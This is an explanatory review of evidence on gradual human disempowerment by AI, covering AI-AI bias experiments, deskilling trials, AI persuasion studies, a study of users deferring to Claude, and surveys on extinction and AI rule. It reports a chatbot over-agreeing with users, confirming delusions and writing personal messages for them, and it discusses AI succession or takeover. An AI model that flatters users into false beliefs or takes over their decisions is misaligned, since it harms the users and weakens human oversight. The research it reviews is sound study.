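No society yet runs without human labour, so nobody can observe whether people's rights would outlast their usefulness. Researchers have started to test some of the earlier steps in the theory of gradual disempowerment. They have measured whether AI systems favour text written by other AI systems, whether people who rely on AI lose the skill to check it, whether AI can out-argue people, and how often users let it decide personal matters for them. Companies and governments also publish figures on how much work AI does. There is still little evidence on the later step, whether governments stop listening to people who have lost their bargaining power, apart from comparisons with cases such as the oil states.

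### Whether AI systems favour what AI writes

If AI shopping assistants preferred advertisements written by AI, they would steer money away from people who write their own, even if nobody intended it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for this preference. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries from Wikipedia, and had each model write its own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human text to a list of features, so that the models had the facts but not the wording. The same five models then saw each human version paired with an AI version, in both orders, and recommended one item from the pair.

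Models might choose machine-written text because it is better. To allow for this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants make the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The researchers count only the difference between the models' choices and the assistants' choices as bias.

| Machine text written by | Kind of text | People chose the machine version | Models chose the machine version |
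|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, smaller for abstracts, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the human ones, so the models' preference there may partly reflect better quality. Only six people judged each kind of text, so the human percentages are rough.

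Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have responded to style rather than authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, defend the quality of the human texts. Sellers often hire professionals to describe their products, and academics write their abstracts carefully.

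A re-analysis helps with Yu's question, and is also useful because Kulveit helped both to run the experiment and to develop the theory it supports. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and tested whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. For products, models preferred their own text to the human version 78.8 per cent of the time, and preferred other models' text to the human version 77.5 per cent of the time. To test whether chance could produce this difference, he reassigned the author labels among the models in all 120 possible ways. The difference was at least as large in 29 of them.

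Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would probably have shown an advantage of 3.4 points or more but cannot rule out a smaller one. The preference for machine prose in general is much bigger, with all five models choosing GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 per cent of the time. Żatuchin is the preprint's only author and works at a company, Rankfor.AI, as well as a university, but his reconstructed figures match all 75 published values.

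He also found that the order of the texts mattered a great deal. In one run GPT-3.5 picked whichever film summary came second about nine times out of ten. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favouring either side, but it also hides real preferences. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80 per cent of the time and chooses the machine's text in 90 per cent of the remaining cases. It would seem to prefer machine text only

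0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

of the time. The true preference could therefore be stronger than the table suggests. A buyer that chooses by position is also a bad buyer, and a firm that noticed would have good reason to replace it.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang examined the same question in recruitment, where applicants use AI to polish their CVs and employers use it to screen them. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an abstract that puts the models' bias towards their own CVs over human-written ones at 68 to 88 per cent, even with content quality held constant. The abstract also reports that models preferred their own CVs to those of other models. This does not fit well with Żatuchin's result, although the two studies used different tasks and he could not exclude a small effect.

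A shared preference among models for AI-written prose is enough to put people who compete with AI at a disadvantage, whether or not a model recognises its own writing. Most could respond by having AI write their advertisements too, at a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". This would be unfair to anyone who could not afford it, but it is far from an economy in which machine firms trade only with each other. In the experiments, the two texts in a pair described the same item, so a model could choose only by the wording. A real purchasing system would also compare prices and delivery dates, which might easily outweigh a preference for a certain style.

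### Skills that people fail to learn, or lose

A tax office can go back to working by hand only if somebody there still knows how to assess a return. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on how AI affects learning a new skill at work. In it, 52 programmers were given two tasks that required Trio, a Python package for writing programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to check code written by AI.

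The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole task finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. People who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their errors had the lowest score, 24 per cent, and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes. However, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI group into six patterns of use, so each average is based on about four people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and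 those who asked questions may just have been keener to learn.

The trial measured what people learned in about half an hour, so it cannot show whether they would have caught up after a month of using Trio. Coding agents now do far more on their own than the assistant in the trial did. Programmers may therefore have even less reason to learn, or fewer of them may need to know Trio at all.

The best-known evidence on losing skills people already have comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the four Polish centres where they worked introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction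 and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

The natural explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to spot adenomas, but the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since AI generally raises detection in trials, something else may have changed as well. A stronger study would take AI away from some doctors at random, then follow them long enough to see whether their skill returned.

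Whether whole organisations lose abilities in this way is still a matter of argument. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes managers who take plausible AI output as proof that they no longer need skilled staff. They stop hiring juniors and discover what they have lost only when something breaks. The paper is a synthesis with no new data, but it cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In that trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the misjudgement is still relevant because a firm that relied on its employees' impressions might not notice a decline in ability either.

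Data on learning will be hard to get at a larger scale, because trials can measure it only in small groups, and usage records rarely show what people learned, though they cover huge numbers of them.

### AI against expert persuaders

People who can still vote could use their votes to protect themselves, unless AI came to shape what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that AI can do this. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

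In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. To make the human side as persuasive as they could, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the best persuaders, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the topics, were paid to research them in advance, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them came back for a second experiment after spending eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

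| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |

The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, in case the averages hid a few exceptional ones. The best, a coached debater, was still 4 points behind the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans.

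The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, whereas the debaters had written about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A limit on message length might therefore make the contest roughly fair again. But an AI that only ties with a champion debater is still powerful in a campaign, because a party can run a million copies of it at once, far more than the number of champions it could hire.

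In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. This partly answers the suspicion that participants were only moving a slider to be polite.

All these conversations were in writing, with people who had agreed to take part. A voter at home can ignore the message and will also hear from the other side. If both parties use equally good AI, the effects may largely cancel out. People also gave the AI the positions it argued for, so the results suggest that power could shift to whoever owns the most persuasive AI, not necessarily to machines. Power would shift to machines if the AI began to choose the causes, or if people came to rely on its advice about which causes to support.

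### Conversations in which users hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of such reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They study what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The definition excludes much that might look like disempowerment, such as a sailor losing the ability to navigate by the stars but having GPS. Taking a doctor's advice doesn't count either, unless it leads the patient away from the truth or from what the patient cares about.

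The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. They also looked for signs that it had, such as a user who came back to say they regretted sending a message the AI had written.

| Form | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
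| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the AI | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The two other forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have this severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate cases are more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

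The AI usually agreed too readily rather than inventing anything itself. It often used emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on each confirmation. In conversations about relationships, it wrote complete messages to partners and told users when to send them. Some of these users later wrote that the message "wasn't me".

Rates this low are sensitive to classification errors. AI models rated the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and in a test more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's. But that standard counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success. If, hypothetically, the models wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076 per cent. The models also missed cases because they rated each transcript separately. Someone who ends a marriage on the AI's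 advice and regrets it a year later does not appear in the figures.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Part of the rise came from users bringing Claude more personal problems, but the rate also went up within the riskiest topics. The kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed, people may have become more open with the AI, and new versions of Claude came out at about the same time. The researchers do not claim to know which of these was responsible.

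Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. They also did so more often when they had evidently adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. They gave much lower ratings than usual when there were signs that the AI had led them to act against their own values.

This is perhaps the most important result for the theory, since companies use such ratings to train their models. If people reward an AI for deciding for them, companies could produce AI that does it more and more just by trying to please their customers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training. On 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, selecting the answers it scored highest made such answers neither much more nor much less common.

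The study does not establish how private deference to AI relates to public power. A man who lets Claude write his love letters may still argue for himself at every council meeting. The data come from a single company's chatbot, so they do not show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

### How much of the work AI does

In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. Having people rate a sample of the same work would be a useful check, because language models may be biased when they judge machine-written text.

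If the index is accurate, the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months was extraordinarily fast, and it happened in the field that produces more capable AI. But AI can lead a piece of work under supervision while people still decide which work to do and when to stop it. How much control people keep depends on how well they supervise. The percentage doesn't measure this, because a researcher who repeats the key experiment and one who skims the summary both count as supervising.

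OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet by OpenAI's own figures, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, as Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure, too, is self-reported. It also excludes failed tasks, so the agents must have completed an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. If they succeeded at 60 per cent, for instance, and needed help with half of those, they would have completed 30 per cent without it.

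Companies that build AI are not typical employers. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI, and *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share that do rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. This is the only one of the three figures that does not come from a company selling AI. It is also the crudest, because it counts a bakery that writes its leaflets with a chatbot the same as a bank that lets AI approve loans. Nearly four-fifths of firms do not report using AI, so the theory is about the future for most of the American economy.

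### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as the member of his government in charge of public procurement. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people get official documents on the state's website for online services. Rama said that it would take over decisions on public tenders step by step, and that this would make the tenders free of corruption.

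Legally, Diella, Albania's virtual minister, decides nothing by itself. The constitution allows only people eligible to stand for parliament to become ministers. The decree that appointed the government made Prime Minister Edi Rama personally responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he would be accountable if it awarded a road contract to the wrong firm.

It is harder to establish what Diella decides in practice. When Rama made the announcement, his government did not explain which officials would check Diella's decisions or how it would prevent someone from manipulating the system. In December 2025 the authorities placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whether or not the accusations are true, the case illustrates a weakness in the idea of a minister that nobody can bribe, because someone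 who wanted to fix a tender could still bribe the people who write its instructions and choose its data.

Diella's title gives little indication of its power. A list of tenders would be far more informative if it recorded who scored the bids, who signed the award and how often an official overruled the software. Diella might hold real authority without any legal power if officials signed hundreds of awards and never changed one, but it would be a procurement tool if they regularly reopened its decisions.

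### Use, dependence and authority

The table places each finding at the furthest of three stages that it gives reason to suspect. In the first, people only use AI, in the second they depend on it, and in the third they have lost authority to it. The table also lists what would count as evidence that authority had passed to AI.

| Finding | Furthest stage | Evidence that authority had passed |
|---|---|---|
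| Models prefer machine-written text (Laurito and colleagues) | Use | Firms let AI choose their suppliers and can't reverse its choices |
| Programmers learn less with AI (Shen and Tamkin) | Dependence, at an early stage | Teams accept code that nobody on the staff can judge |
| Doctors find fewer adenomas without AI (Budzyń and colleagues) | Dependence, if AI was the cause | Hospitals follow the software even when doctors disagree |
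| AI persuades better than experts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Use, by whoever deploys it | AI selects the causes it campaigns for |
| Some users let Claude decide for them (Sharma and colleagues) | Authority, over a small number of private lives | The same deference among people who hold public office |
| AI leads research and spreads among firms (Anthropic, OpenAI, the Census Bureau) | Use | Staff can no longer redirect or stop the work |
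| Diella joins Albania's government | Authority in name | Awards that no official is able to overturn |

Most of the evidence is about use, the easiest of the three to measure. A company can count the tasks that AI completes, but to measure dependence it would have to switch the AI off for a while and see what its staff could still do. The Polish doctors come closest to such a test, which was possible only because they still examined some patients without the software. Banks rehearse failures of their computer systems, and a ministry could do the same with its AI at fairly low cost.

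Authority is the hardest to observe, because a decision that nobody challenges looks the same whether people agree with it or have lost the ability to object. Telling the two apart would require a record of how often people try to overrule an AI system, how often they succeed and what they lose by trying. None of the companies or governments described here has published one. The private conversations are a partial exception, because they show that some users gave up their own judgement and later wished they had not, though these users could still close the window and write the next message themselves.

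## What surveys show people think of being replaced

Some users let Claude make personal decisions for them, but surveys suggest that few people want AI to make decisions for everyone. It is harder to tell whether people would mind being replaced. Researchers and pollsters have asked whether human extinction would be bad, how likely AI is to cause it, and which decisions people would leave to AI. In these surveys, they did not ask whether it would be bad for AI to take humanity's place if the machines flourished, though someone else may have. Answers to the other questions are a poor substitute, because someone can dread extinction and still prefer an AI judge to a human one.

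### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought they were wrong, because a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that "immediately kills 80% of the world's population", and one that kills 100 per cent. Most people ranked them in that order, and the researchers then asked them whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than that between the second and third. They counted anyone who chose the step from 80 to 100 per cent as finding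 extinction uniquely bad, since that step adds fewer deaths but ends any chance of recovery.

Other participants read altered versions. The samples were 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. The students saw only two of the versions.

| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad | Students: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
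| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| A future "better than today in every conceivable way" if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without prompting, most people seem to think mainly about the deaths, as Parfit predicted. This is close to Finneron-Burns's view that extinction is wrong because of the pain, death and trauma it causes. But when participants read a description of a wonderful future, a majority in every sample gave the opposite answer.

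The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who read the original version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. The sample was small and came from a newsletter and social media groups on the subject, but the result suggests that people who campaign against extinction judge it differently from most of the public.

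The sterile version comes closest to the peaceful end that Shiller recommends. It doubled the share in Britain, but the smaller rise in the United States could be due to chance, so it is unclear how strongly people would object to human extinction if nobody died early.

The results for the wonderful future don't apply directly to AI either. That future belonged to humans, and participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which machine successors might preserve. A modified experiment could separate the loss of humans from the loss of a rich future by comparing three outcomes: humans carry on, humans die out peacefully and conscious machines flourish, or humans die out and nothing follows. People who mainly want a rich future should see a greater difference between the last two outcomes than between the first two, and people who mainly want humans in it should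 see the opposite.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked a simpler question instead of repeating the three-way comparison: "Would it be good or bad if humanity went extinct" in the next 100 years? About two-thirds of Americans called it bad, in samples of 185 people in 2022 and 251 in 2024. So did 70 per cent of 143 people in China in 2023. Between 7 and 9 per cent called it good, and the rest called it neither. Schubert and his co-authors had found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans called extinction bad, but they had not offered "neither" as an answer.

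The reasons Coleman's American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. A machine civilisation might preserve the progress, so some of these people might mind replacement less than extinction. The participants also did not treat extinction as urgent. The 2024 group ranked preventing it sixth out of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

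### What people fear from AI

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73 per cent concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June, in which 27 per cent thought extinction because of AI was likely. These figures are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

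In The Argument's survey, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. This matters for the theory of gradual disempowerment, which assumes people will respond too late. A quarter of voters think AI will probably end humanity but rank other issues above it, so politicians have little reason to act on the fear.

The worry seems to rank higher elsewhere. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). This does not show that Americans care less, because it is easier to name AI as one of several concerns than as one of only two.

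The survey questions closest to replacement are about work and judgement. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June what AI would do to jobs over the next 20 years, and 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in August 2024. In the October Ipsos poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. These answers show that many people expect a good deal of replacement, but not whether they would accept it if they were well provided for.

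Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2025 wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it "as quickly as possible". The reasons against it that respondents rated highest concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power.

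The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its questions deserve some suspicion, but polls by others had similar results. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a study the same month by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

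Most people seem to object to the danger of superhuman AI rather than to superhuman AI as such. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's survey includes both people who reject superhuman AI altogether and people who might welcome it once it was safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of Americans, a large minority, think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

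Americans are less open to machines that can feel. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which has asked them about this since 2021. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58 per cent that year to 62 per cent in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66 per cent among 1,099 adults in late 2024. The more careful successionists would accept only conscious machines as heirs, but two-thirds of Americans would ban the development of such machines. Some supporters of a ban may want it to prevent the machines from suffering.

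Pauketat and her co-authors put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Only 57 per cent of them supported the ban, and they saw less risk in AI generally. Schubert's British participants and Coleman's American ones also came from Prolific. If Prolific users worry less about AI than most people do, studies that rely on them may understate opposition to replacement.

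### Which decisions people would leave to AI

Many people think AI would govern better than politicians, but very few want it to govern. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on its worldwide Global Dialogues surveys, reports that 37 per cent of respondents in 2025 agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

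In a later round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf, though 37 per cent had thought that AI could decide better. A human deciding for them was the choice of 8.4 per cent, and about half wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Most people seem to agree with Estlund that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. The 37 per cent figure may also reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI.

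Most participants in that round were under 35, and all had internet access and used Prolific, so they do not represent the world's population. But older people and people with less internet access are probably not much keener on AI rule.

Americans are similarly reluctant to hand individual decisions to AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About half opposed any use of AI in these decisions. A third would let it assist with hiring. That is compatible with a civilisation that runs on AI, as long as the person making the final decision still exercises judgement.

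### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, which asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent on one version of the question, according to the *FAQ* published by AI Impacts, which ran the survey.

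The question combines two outcomes that people may judge very differently. Two researchers could both answer 20 per cent, one thinking of everyone dying and the other of people living comfortably under AI. The answer also doesn't show whether the person would regret the outcome. Someone who looks forward to succession might give a higher figure than someone who dreads it.

AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* says that nearly four times as many researchers did not respond to its survey as did, and that the group does not know the views of those who didn't. AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only worried people by inviting everyone to a survey about progress in the field and offering money. That should help, though people could still drop out once they saw the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also quotes critics who think the focus on speculative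 futures distracts from harms that AI already causes.

Extinction looks like a minor concern in other surveys. University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, which Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes was before reasoning models arrived. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers were *most* worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is consistent with the median of 5 per cent, because a researcher can think there is a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now.

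None of these surveys asked researchers whether succession would be acceptable. So the best evidence available still includes Samuel's conversations at the symposium on worthy successors and Teslo's guess about support for handover, though neither comes from a proper sample.

### Whether practically nobody wants AI to take over

In the surveys closest to the question of replacement, only a small minority of people want AI to have the final decision. Torres writes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, approximately 8.3 billion do not want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Torres cites no poll for this number, which includes babies too young to have an opinion, but is right that most people do not want this.

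The claim of near-unanimity goes too far. If 3.7 per cent of the world's population wanted AI to make community decisions for them, that would be about 300 million people. They might still refuse to let AI run the planet, and such small shares are unreliable. If 8 per cent of participants clicked at random among four answers, they would add 2 percentage points to each. The surveys are much better evidence that a large majority does not want this than that nobody does.

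Torres also discusses the reply that people have never heard the case for a posthuman paradise and would be persuaded if they understood it. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, hinted at this argument in an interview with Jon Stewart, who rejected it. Torres finds it highly dubious.

The reply is right that opinion can change. Reading two or three sentences about the future more than tripled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. But no one in that experiment read about a paradise for machines. The sentences described a human paradise, and reading them made people more opposed to losing humanity.

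Other surveys have asked people to assume that AI does the job better. In the later Global Dialogues round, 66 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 71 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than humans. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans about an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than people. 81 per cent still wanted both AI and a human involved, and only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone. So the promise of better results does not persuade most people, at least not at first. But about a third of the Global Dialogues participants did not say "never" to AI making the rules, and accuracy is a much smaller benefit than an end to disease or poverty.

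Experience with AI has not won people over so far either. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent between late 2024 and summer 2026. Over the same period, confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46 per cent, and the share who felt angry about it rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried as everyone else. The AIMS comparison gives slightly more support to the idea that experience wins people over, since the Prolific participants had more experience with AI and feared it less. However, the researchers could not explain most of the differences with what they had measured.

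None of this refutes the reply, because using a chatbot is very different from understanding a proposal to replace humanity. In a fair test, researchers would explain the promised benefits and the objections to a random half of a representative sample, then ask everyone the same questions again some weeks later. Until someone runs such a test, the prediction that people would change their minds is a guess and cannot be treated as their agreement.

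### What a majority can settle

Public opinion matters most to the argument from consent. If two-thirds of people say that AI should never make the rules they live under, nobody can legitimately hand government over to AI on their behalf, however well it would govern.

A poll in favour of handover would establish much less, because answering an online survey does not authorise anything, and respondents may have thought about the question for only ten seconds. Using AI every day is not consent to a handover either, since by the Rutgers figures most people who use it would not let it make the final decision.

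Public opinion cannot show whether replacing humans would be bad. If 90 per cent of people came to believe that machines were conscious, their belief would not make the machines conscious. Surveys also cannot establish whether Parfit or the participants who disagreed with him were right. The British public gave opposite answers to the plain question and to a version that described a wonderful future, and the percentages do not show which answer was wiser. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but reflective people can also be wrong.

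Opposition could still make the outcome worse. A government that handed power to AI against the wishes of most citizens would have to deceive or force them, and some would resist. Even a kind and competent AI would then begin its rule over a population that had tried to prevent it. Torres complains that people who want a world run by AI have thought too little about how the transition would happen.
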